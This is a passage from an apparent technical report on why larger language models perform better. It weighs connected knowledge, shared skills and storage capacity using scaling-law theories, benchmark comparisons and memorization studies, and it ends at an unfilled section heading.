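Whether AI benchmarks overlap this much depends on what counts as a skill. Chemistry and law exams both require an AI model to understand the question, follow the instructions and rule out wrong options. But they share few facts, and if each test drew on only 5% of the skills, the correlation would be 0.05. Thomson's model therefore works better as a version of the shared-machinery explanation, with hundreds of small all-purpose skills instead of one big one, than as an account of stored facts. It also assumes that skills vary independently across test-takers, which is unrealistic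 for AI models of different sizes. A larger AI model tends to be stronger in nearly all skills, which would raise the correlations further.

Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, is the psychological theory closest to the connectedness hypothesis. In this theory, abilities start out independent but strengthen one another as they develop, as when a larger vocabulary makes reading easier for a child and reading teaches the child more words. Krakauer also cites an extension by Savi and colleagues (2019), who picture intelligence as a growing network of densely connected facts and procedures.

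A simplified version with two subjects shows how this works. Let x be a model's level in chemistry and y its level in law:

x = a + my and y = b + mx

Here a and b are the levels the model would reach in each subject without help from the other, and m is the strength of the help. Solving the equations gives x = (a + mb)/(1 − m²), and the same for y with a and b swapped. If a and b are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between x and y is 2m/(1 + m²). When m is one third, the correlation is exactly 0.6, as in Thomson's example.

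Experiments that measure transfer between subjects are better evidence than any correlation, because changing one subject could distinguish these two mechanisms and a table of scores could not. Suppose a and b are both 40, so the model reaches 60 in each subject. If better chemistry teaching raises a to 48, chemistry rises to 69 and law rises to 63, because the improvement in chemistry itself helps with law. In Thomson's model, law improves only if the teaching strengthens skills that both tests use, and any other text that exercised those skills would have worked equally well.

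### Uneven performance

Results from late 2026 show that models with similar general scores do only roughly equally well on particular tasks, which suggests that a single ability does not determine everything. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as its general index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. These gaps are modest compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

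Larger gaps appear outside the benchmarks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch AI's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists six models and 11 tasks for this round. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%.

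A month later their successors were far apart on real work, although they roughly tie at the top of the general index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Neither they nor the other four models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 11 tasks. Each is worth about 9 points, so two of them could produce most of a 17-point difference. Still, a tie on dozens of benchmarks did not guarantee a tie on work that requires a model to gather context and use tools.

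Models also share some weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to about 86% when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in a preliminary test, so the results show that these weaknesses exist but not how common they are in ordinary use.

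A general factor can't reveal a weakness that all models share. The ADeLe Team, who developed a different method of evaluating AI, point out that factor analysis explains only the differences between models, so an ability they all have or all lack doesn't appear. For example, three models might score 20, 22 and 24 at reading clocks and 80, 85 and 90 in law. The correlation is perfect and one component explains all the variance, but every model is bad at reading clocks. The team adds that the number of factors found varies from one to three across studies, mainly because the studies used different generations of models and too narrow a range of tests.

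Shared weaknesses do count against the deep world. Kelly and colleagues contrast the failures on their exam with AI's recent achievements, including a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams. The improvements behind that performance did not make models reliable at counting mugs. This contrast is weaker evidence against the connectedness hypothesis, which doesn't predict that every improvement spreads everywhere. Learning about algorithms would do little to help a model find the steam in a photograph.

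## Does the scaling law require connected knowledge?

In the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss due to limited model size follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to the parameter count N raised to a fixed negative power. Theories in which pieces of knowledge have no links can produce this power law, even though a collection of unrelated facts might seem unlikely to yield such a smooth curve. Theories that rely on links can produce it too, so the theories differ mainly in their other predictions.

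### A power law from separate skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list, and a model either has it or lacks it. Models learn the most often used quanta first. If k is a quantum's rank in order of use, the probability that a randomly chosen token calls for it is

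p_k = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

The positive number α sets how quickly use falls with rank. Dividing by ζ(1+α), the sum of k^−(1+α) over all ranks k, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that every token needs exactly one quantum, and that the loss on a token is b if the model lacks the quantum and a if it has it. A model with the n most used quanta then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

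The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that need something the model lacks. Adding up k^−(1+α) for all ranks beyond n gives almost the same result as the area under the curve x^−(1+α) from n to infinity, which is n^−α/α. Therefore

L ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α ζ(1+α))

If every quantum takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/C quanta. Replacing n with N/C makes the remaining loss proportional to N^−α, the parameter term of the Chinchilla formula.

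As an example, take α = 0.5. The most used skill then serves 38% of tokens and the hundredth serves 0.04%.

| Skills learned | Tokens that need a missing skill | Training text needed (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% | 1 |
| 400 | 3.8% | 8 |
| 1,600 | 1.9% | 64 |

Learning four times as many skills halves the remaining loss, because 4^(−0.5) is one half. The last column also assumes that a model needs the same number of examples to learn each skill. The 400th skill appears one eighth as often as the 100th, so learning it takes eight times as much text. In general, the remaining loss falls with the amount of text D as D^(−α/(1+α)), which is D^(−1/3) here.

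In this derivation, knowing one skill doesn't make any other skill easier to learn or more useful. The quantization model is therefore close to a mathematical version of the storage explanation, in which a larger model is better because it can store more.

However, different subjects can share a skill even if the skills themselves are independent. If arithmetic is a single quantum, chemistry text can supply the examples of it that a model was missing and so make the model better at accounting. The quantization model allows this kind of transfer but doesn't predict how much occurs.

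*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the recovered Chinchilla data and got exponents of 0.347 for parameters and 0.367 for text. Given the parameter exponent, the quantization model predicts a text exponent of 0.347/1.347, or 0.26, which is clearly too low. This counts more against the model's simple assumptions about how much text or space a skill needs than against its assumption that skills are independent. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more from the same text, which their model ignores. They also suggest that a hierarchy of quanta, in which some depend on others, might be more realistic.

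### Steps beneath the smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues tested their mechanism on 500 artificial puzzles. In each one, a small network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. The positions differed between puzzles, and the puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so some came up far more often than others. On any single puzzle, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly once the network was large enough. The average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, close to the predicted power law.

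The pattern is less clear in real text. In Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text, the loss on a few tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as a sign that predicting most tokens depends on several quanta.

They also looked for quanta directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters the smallest Pythia model relied on to predict them. One group consisted of numbers that continue a sequence. Group size fell as rank to the power −1.24, against a predicted −1.08, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support, because many other values would also have been consistent with the prediction. The prediction is also uncertain because it came from a fit that left out the loss no model can remove. Barkeshli and colleagues find that including this loss nearly doubles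 the fitted exponent, which would move the prediction to about −1.16.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides much more detailed evidence from over 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens in their contexts. Each token's loss typically stayed high, dropped within a short interval and then levelled off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and called the middle of the drop its learning time. The drops had much the same shape and differed mainly in timing. Many tokens had early learning times and progressively fewer had late ones, roughly following a power law. Wang and colleagues used these times and one shared drop shape to reconstruct how fast the average loss fell.

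The same method works for model size. The researchers trained 60 models, from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens each, and recorded the size at which each token's loss dropped. These sizes again accounted for the smooth curve.

This result supports the quantization model's central idea that the smooth curve is an average over many local steps. It doesn't show how many tokens have more than one step, because the fitted curve allows each token only one. It also doesn't explain why models learn some tokens late. A model might learn a drug's side effect late because few texts mention it, or because it first has to learn what kidneys do. Only the second reason involves a link between pieces of knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on the same tokens dropped at similar times in separate runs, so chance is an unlikely cause, but rarity and prerequisites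 would both produce that pattern.

In one experiment, giving more weight to texts with many tokens that were about to become learnable made the loss on unseen text fall 11% faster. This weighting should work whether the tokens became learnable late because they were rare or because the model had to learn other things first.

Prerequisites would delay some useful skills, so a model would no longer learn skills strictly in order of how much they are used. The scaling curve could still be a power law. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) proves that the same set of learnable pieces can produce a range of exponents, depending on the order in which a system acquires them. In one example, learning the most important pieces first gives an exponent of 0.6, while orders that leave early gaps give 0.15, 0.25 or 0.40. All of these are power laws, so we can't tell from the curve's form or slope whether prerequisites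 delayed any skills.

### Features that overlap

In the quantization model, a small network completely lacks the less frequently used skills. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that real models instead store nearly everything, but imprecisely.

A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. A feature, such as being the name of a month, corresponds to a direction in this m-dimensional space. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another, so a model with more features than dimensions must let some of them overlap, which is called superposition. When the network reads one feature, it also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. Liu and colleagues call this noise between stored features interference, a word that elsewhere in this report means harmful transfer between subjects.

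The size of the noise depends on how much the directions overlap. At width m, the squared cosine of the angle between two random directions averages 1/m, which is 0.001 for a width of 1,000 and 0.00025 for a width of 4,000. If the loss comes mainly from these overlaps, it should fall in proportion to 1/m.

To test this, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of up to 10,240 features and then recover them. Each feature was present or absent independently of the others. They controlled how much the features overlapped by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally pulls parameters towards zero. With little overlap, the networks kept only the most frequent features, and loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the quantization model. With strong overlap, loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns.

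Four families of real language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, gave a similar result. Their loss fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). In the Chinchilla models, the parameter count N grows roughly as m^2.52, so a loss proportional to 1/m would fall as N^−0.40. The measured exponent is about −0.35.

Since the features in the small networks were independent, this explanation doesn't need links either. But a matching exponent doesn't prove the mechanism. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the measurements of overlap in real models come from the final layer, which turns the internal lists into predictions, and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues also don't explain the effect of depth (the number of successive layers), which they expect to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters. If larger models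 gain by combining facts over several steps, some of that gain could come from depth.

Some overlap between features can be useful when the features are related. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network to record which of 10,000 common words occur in stretches of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the presence of one is evidence for the other. With a width of 200, the network clustered words by meaning. At 800 the clusters were weaker, although weight decay brought them back.

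In this experiment, links between words mattered most when the network had little room to store each word separately. Similarly, the compressed word table of Landauer and Dumais did poorly when it had too many dimensions. Both results count against the strong form of the connectedness hypothesis, in which learning one subject helps more with others as the model grows. They are only suggestive, though, because recovering a list of words is far simpler than predicting text.

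Overlap may also affect the order of learning. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports that a simple network without superposition learns features one after another, whereas superposition mixes the features so the network learns them at more similar rates.

### Random walks on graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on data that contained no knowledge of the world. They generated many random walks on graphs, which are sets of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. A random walk starts at one node and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. The transformers' task was to predict the next node.

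One graph had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges placed at random, so a typical node had about 13 neighbours. Neither the nodes nor the moves between them had frequencies that followed a power law. The loss still fell as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent of about 1.03. The average squared error of this fit was less than a sixth of that of an exponential fit.

The quantization model therefore can't be the only explanation for a scaling law, because it requires the frequencies of skills in the data to follow a power law. Connected knowledge isn't necessary either. The network has to learn a large table of probabilities. An edge in this graph is only a possible next step, and learning one node's neighbours reveals almost nothing about another's.

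The exponent did differ between graphs:

| Type of graph | Nodes | Edges | Neighbours per node | Parameter exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Random | 8,192 | 53,292 | 13 | 1.03 |
| With hubs | 8,192 | 49,131 | 12 | 0.82 |
| Random | 50,000 | 2 million | 80 | 2.44 |

Among the random graphs, those with more neighbours per node have higher exponents, but they also have more nodes, and either difference could be responsible. The two graphs with 8,192 nodes are a closer match. One of them has hubs, a few nodes with very many neighbours, and its exponent is 0.21 lower. But these two graphs have nearly the same number of edges and differ mainly in how the edges are distributed. The gap is also not large, since each exponent varied with a standard deviation of about 0.13 across different amounts of training data. The experiments therefore don't establish whether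 connectivity itself changes the exponent. Comparing graphs with 8,192 nodes each and 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 edges would be a better test.

Barkeshli and colleagues also varied how closely the training data resembled real language. The parameter exponent was 0.98 for artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer language model, and about 0.50 for both text from a two-layer model and real text. Gains from size were therefore slower when the text had richer structure. If links between pieces of knowledge made extra parameters more valuable, we might expect the opposite. However, real text also has more complex grammar and longer-range context, so this comparison is only weak evidence about knowledge in particular.

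### Predicting the exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) relies on links between words in the same passage rather than between pieces of knowledge. Its theory covers how loss falls with more training text, not with more parameters.

It starts from two measurable properties of a body of text. The statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. (This β is not the β of the Chinchilla formula.) The uncertainty about the next token also falls as a reader uses more of the preceding tokens, and the part that more context can still remove after n tokens shrinks as n^−γ.

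In a training set of P tokens, chance fluctuations in how often tokens occur together have a size of about P^(−1/2). A model can detect a connection between tokens n apart only if its strength, n^−β, exceeds these fluctuations. The greatest useful distance is therefore about P^(1/(2β)). Substituting this distance for n in n^−γ makes the remaining loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. A hundred times as much text should then extend the useful distance about 14-fold and cut the remaining loss by 57%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The losses of networks they trained on each collection agreed well with these predictions. This is a demanding test because the theory has no free constants to adjust afterward.

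In these experiments, earlier text helped prediction only over a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. The theory would cover "kidney" making "dialysis" more likely in the next sentence. It doesn't address whether learning chemistry from one document helps a model predict a legal document, so its success is not evidence for links between subjects.

### Theories in which links do the work

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) treats connectedness as a variable. In Brill's theory, every possible input is a point on a grid, and two neighbouring points are linked if the same rule gives the right answer for both. A model can only memorise a point without links, much like the founding date of a hacking contest. When links are rare, the points form many separate clusters. Once the share of linked neighbours passes a threshold, one giant cluster spans the grid. Physicists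 call this percolation, and it also occurs when pores in rock join up until water can pass through.

Near the threshold, the sizes of the separate clusters follow a power law and each cluster acts as a skill, which reproduces the quantization model. Well above the threshold, the giant cluster dominates and a larger network approximates one continuous rule more closely. Loss follows a power law in both cases. Brill has tested this only on simulated data, but if he is right, the curve would have the same form for connected and fragmented data.

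*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) comes closest to the connectedness hypothesis. In its theory, a model can learn a concept from a text only if it has already learned all the other concepts in that text. Suppose one text is about enzymes, another about enzymes and the liver, and a third about enzymes, the liver and drug doses. The model learns about enzymes from the first text, which lets it learn about the liver from the second and then about doses from the third. Without the first text, it learns nothing from the other two. In the quantization model, removing the first text would only reduce the model's practice with one skill.

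Nayak and Varshney then build skills out of concepts. Advanced skills have simpler ones as prerequisites. Two skills at the same level have a link if they occur together often enough in the training texts, and a model can combine any two skills that a chain of links connects, even if no text contains both. Let c be the average number of links per skill and g the share of skills in the largest connected group. For a large random network of skills,

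g = 1 − e^(−cg)

If c is 1 or less, the only solution is g = 0. Above 1, a large group appears quickly. A task that needs four skills succeeds at least when all four belong to the group, which has probability g^4:

| Links per skill (c) | Skills in the largest group (g) | All four skills in the group (g^4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 12% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
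| 3 | 94% | 78% |

Larger training budgets add links, so performance on such a task should stay near zero and then rise steeply. If a task mixes skills from several levels, performance should improve in several bursts with plateaus between them, so a plateau need not mark a limit. Nayak and Varshney also derive the Chinchilla result that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion.

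The theory is less successful on the scaling law itself. It gives only a lower bound on the loss, and the measured curve lies above this bound. Nayak and Varshney illustrate the jumps and plateaus with invented numbers, such as 100 levels of 1,000 skills each, rather than with trained networks.

Sudden jumps are also possible without links. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites work by Okawa and others on tasks that need several skills at once. If the skills are independent, their success rates multiply, so performance on the task can improve abruptly while each skill improves smoothly. With five such skills, a model that is 50% reliable at each completes the task about 3% of the time, and one that is 90% reliable at each completes it about 59% of the time.

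Nayak and Varshney's theory makes a more distinctive prediction about texts that combine two skills. Suppose a developer removes every text that combines statistics with genetics, but adds enough text on each subject alone to keep both skills as common as before. The quantization model predicts no change, but under Nayak and Varshney's theory a language model may lose the ability to combine the two skills, along with other combinations whose chains included that link.

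### The weight of a smooth curve

A smooth power law is evidence that knowledge is connected only if it is more likely when knowledge is connected than when it is not. Suppose the probabilities are 95% and 90%. Seeing a power law should then raise someone's confidence that knowledge is connected from 50% to only about 51%. The true probabilities are unknown, but they are probably close, because power laws arise from independent skills, overlapping features and random walks.

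The slope of the curve would be better evidence if connected and unconnected knowledge led to different exponents, but there is no agreed prediction that they do. The exponent also depends on how researchers measure it, as the Pythia fit showed.

The power law is equally weak evidence against connectedness. The quantization model shows that independent skills are enough to produce the curve, but it doesn't show that a language model's skills are independent. The curve can't settle this because average loss would fall a little further whether learning more chemistry improved the model's predictions about pharmacology or the model just stored a few more unrelated facts.

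## How much of the gain from size is room for more facts?

Each parameter can hold only so much information, so a larger network has room for more. The storage explanation treats this as the main reason larger models are better. It is strongest for facts that a model can't work out from anything else, such as dates, names and court rulings. Every subject has a few such facts that appear often and many more that appear rarely, and a larger model learns more of the rare ones.

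If room for more facts accounts for most of the gain from size, recall of rare facts should closely track parameter count, and a small model with facts stored outside its parameters should do nearly as well as a large one. Researchers have tested both predictions.

### Counting bits in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of people who don't exist. A program drew each person's details at random, so no model could work them out, and the researchers knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. They measured it in bits. Picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits:

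| Detail | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.6 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |

That makes about 48 bits per person. (The biographies also named the city where the person worked, but the employer determined it.) With 10 million people, knowing which of 160 million possible names are in use adds about 5 bits per person, for a total of roughly 530 million bits.

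A model can also store part of a fact. A model that has learned nothing gives the right birth city a probability of 1/200. If training raises that probability to 1/50, the model has stored 2 of the 7.6 bits. If training raises it to 1, the model has stored all of them. Adding up these gains gives a minimum for how much information the model contains.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that well-trained models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or depth. The 10 million biographies would therefore need about 265 million parameters. With some further training, the models could answer questions about the people or compare two birthdays, so they had not just memorised sentences. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, so the facts took up a quarter of the available space. Rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

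At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which together have about 20 billion words. That estimate assumes the text contains less than 0.7 bits of new fact per word, which nobody has measured.

If the estimate is even roughly right, the storage explanation has a problem. A 7-billion-parameter model would have room for nearly everything in the reference books, yet models a hundred times larger still recall more facts. The likely reason is that real training stores facts far less efficiently. A model reached 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording. When each fact appeared 100 times, the model stored only 1 bit per parameter.

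Junk text did more damage. When the researchers mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 exposures. At that rate, the 7-billion-parameter model would hold about 44 megabytes. More exposure recovered most of the loss. Adding a special token at the start of every useful text reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold, so better-labelled data can partly substitute for extra parameters.

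### Why estimates of capacity differ

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how many fewer bits it took to describe the strings with the model than without it. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 3.15 gigabytes.

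The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues measured how much arbitrary data a network can store when it only has to reproduce the data. Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts attached to names, which a model had to learn from varied sentences. A network has room for fewer facts if it must also be able to retrieve them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different kind of small network that memorised random labels. The number of bits per parameter therefore depends on the network and the task, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to parameters.

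Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about individual examples and learned more reusable patterns. Modern models are far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters that learned from about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times what it could memorise at 3.6 bits per parameter. Lack of room pushed these models towards general patterns, much as compression helped Landauer and Dumais's word table. A larger model has more room for facts but is under less pressure to learn general patterns.

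### Recall follows size more closely than reasoning does

Li's results from testing language models on obscure questions support the first prediction. Across 93 models with published sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variance in scores. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored 0.13 points higher per month of release date at a fixed size, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

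In Li's comparison of 30 models, size accounted for 52% of the variance in scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test that requires more reasoning. Scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. A year of better training therefore added about 24 points without any extra parameters, but it hardly changed how many obscure facts a model knew.

Li chose his questions in a way that favors his result. He used six models of increasing strength to sort the questions by difficulty, and dropped any that a stronger model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This removed about 15% of the questions and made scores on the rest more likely to rise with size. However, size also accounted for 90% of the variance in scores on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that he didn't write. Only 10 models had published scores on that set.

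Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, provide a separate check. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then compared the titles, authors and dates with library databases. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this equation:

quality = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c)

P is the number of parameters. S is the number of published works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in training data. a, b and c are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and topic together accounted for 60% of the variance, and for 74 to 94% within single families of models. In three of the four families, a tenfold increase in size raised quality by 0.22 to 0.24. A tenfold increase in the literature on a topic raised it by only about 0.08.

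Released models differ in many ways besides size, so experiments that separate storage from computation are more informative. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model gives it more parameters without more arithmetic per token. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) found that memorisation kept improving as experts were added, while reasoning levelled off. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that, among models with the same training loss, those using more computation per token reasoned better.

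Looped models run the same layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), small models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), looped models roughly matched ordinary models with the same effective depth and several times as many parameters on several simple reasoning tasks, but the looped models were worse at memorising.

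Parameters still matter for skills other than recall. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) compares the best model size for knowledge questions and for code at a fixed training budget. Knowledge questions needed more parameters, even when the same share of the training data was relevant to each skill. But for both skills, the best size increased as the share of relevant data grew.

### The falling size needed for a fixed score

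*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, among open models released since 2023, the size needed to match a given performance halved about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the size falls about 12-fold in a year, so a model with 5.6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter model from a year earlier. The trend comes from five benchmarks, and the researchers note that the rate depends on which ones they use. Some of the fall may also reflect training aimed at popular tests.

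Recall of rare facts has not followed this trend. Li calculates that the trend would imply a gain of 1.29 points a month on his questions at a fixed model size, ten times what he observed. Much of what a large model could do in 2023 evidently didn't require its size, but its knowledge of obscure facts largely did. Room for facts is therefore a good explanation for large models' advantage at trivia, but a poor one for the advantage they once had at everything else.

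### Facts that are stored but out of reach

Room for more facts accounts for only part of the gain from size, even on factual questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to produce. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of unstored facts from 85% to 23%. As the models grew, failures to recall stored facts made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

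The strongest models in that study, including GPT-5, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested. They still failed to recall 26 to 34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11 to 12% when they could reason first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also finds that reasoning lets models produce facts they otherwise don't, and that it helps weaker models more. A better score on a factual test can therefore come from better recall of the same stored facts.

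The benefit of more room depends on how obscure the facts are. On Li's hardest questions, leading models scored only about 22 to 28%, and reasoning before answering didn't help.

### Moving facts out of the network

The second prediction is that a small model with a separate store should nearly match a large one. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025). They sorted 3.2 billion documents by topic into a four-level tree, which divides 16 broad groups into ever narrower ones. Each group has its own block of parameters. For each question, a small main network fetches the four blocks along the best-matching branch and leaves the rest in storage.

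Their main network has 160 million parameters, and it fetches 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion. As a control, they replaced the fetched blocks with one general-purpose block of the same size. The table also includes an ordinary model with 410 million parameters. All three had 2.2 trillion tokens of training in total:

| Model | Specific knowledge | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, general-purpose block | 35.7% | 47.9% |
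| Small network, fetched blocks | 40.3% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary 410-million-parameter model | 41.1% | 53.2% |

The specific-knowledge tests include trivia and school science, and the common-knowledge tests include understanding a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. Fetching the right blocks closed 85% of the gap between the small and larger models on specific knowledge (4.6 of 5.4 points) and 15% on common knowledge (0.8 of 5.3 points). In this comparison, room for facts accounts for most of the gain from size on the specific-knowledge tests but little of it on the common-knowledge tests.

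These percentages are only a rough guide to larger models, because both networks are tiny by current standards. But the memory clearly held facts. It raised a 1.4-billion-parameter network's accuracy on the atomic numbers of the rarest elements from 17% to 83%. For a smaller network, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank cut accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%.

The facts still took up parameters, since the bank is 29 times the size of the small network. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that instead learn during training to look facts up in an ordinary database, and concludes that this takes less capacity than remembering them.

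Engram is a simpler store, a table that the model looks up using the last two or three tokens. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, added it to a mixture-of-experts model. They removed 17 of the model's 72 selectable experts to make room, so the total stayed at 26.7 billion parameters and the computation per token didn't change. The score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 50.9% to 55.9%. Two factual tests gained less, with TriviaQA rising from 48.8% to 50.7% and PopQA from 19.2% to 19.4%. If the store only added facts, the factual tests should have gained most.

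Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the work the table saves. An ordinary network may need six layers to assemble "Diana, Princess of Wales" from separate tokens. With the table, the fifth layer's internal representations resembled those of about the twelfth layer in the original model, which left more layers for harder work. Stored knowledge thus helped reasoning by freeing general capacity, which fits the shared-machinery explanation better than the one based on connectedness.

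When the team switched off the table after training, the model kept only 29 to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. Reading tests supply the facts in their passages, so this doesn't prove that reasoning survives without facts. The team focused on these two kinds of test because removing a component that a network has learned to use can disrupt other tasks unpredictably. The table also couldn't replace the experts. The best split gave it 20 to 25% of the parameters inactive for any one token, and larger shares made the loss worse.

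In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed components of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights that barely affect its average loss across many texts. A component used only for a few memorised passages should have little effect on that average. After the removal, the model recited less text word for word and was worse at recalling facts. Its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions from a supplied passage were largely preserved, but its arithmetic got worse. Arithmetic seems to depend on narrow, specialised parts of the network too, so the division between facts and reasoning is not clean.

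### Karpathy's case for growing before shrinking

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that models are so large because they are trained to memorise the internet. This is hard to avoid because demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. For example, a doctor's account of why a patient fainted contains useful reasoning, but also drug names and doses. A model trained to predict that account has to learn the names and doses to lower its loss, even if developers want only the reasoning.

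Karpathy concluded that models must get larger before they can get smaller. A large model can learn from the mixed text and help rewrite it into a cleaner form, then a second model can train on the result and improve it again, and so on. He expected this process to eventually produce a training set good enough to make even GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, strong by 2024 standards, though it might lack some knowledge of chemistry.

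The evidence fits the general direction of this forecast, since the model size needed for a given performance has fallen quickly while the size needed for obscure facts has not. But the trend Xiao and colleagues measured doesn't separate the effect of rewritten data from that of other training improvements, so it can't confirm Karpathy's reason for the forecast.

The entanglement he describes is also different from connectedness. It means that reasoning and facts appear in the same texts, which could be true even if no fact about chemistry helped with law. If he is right, a developer may need a large model to produce the training data, but the final model needn't be large to reason well.

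### What this means for connectedness

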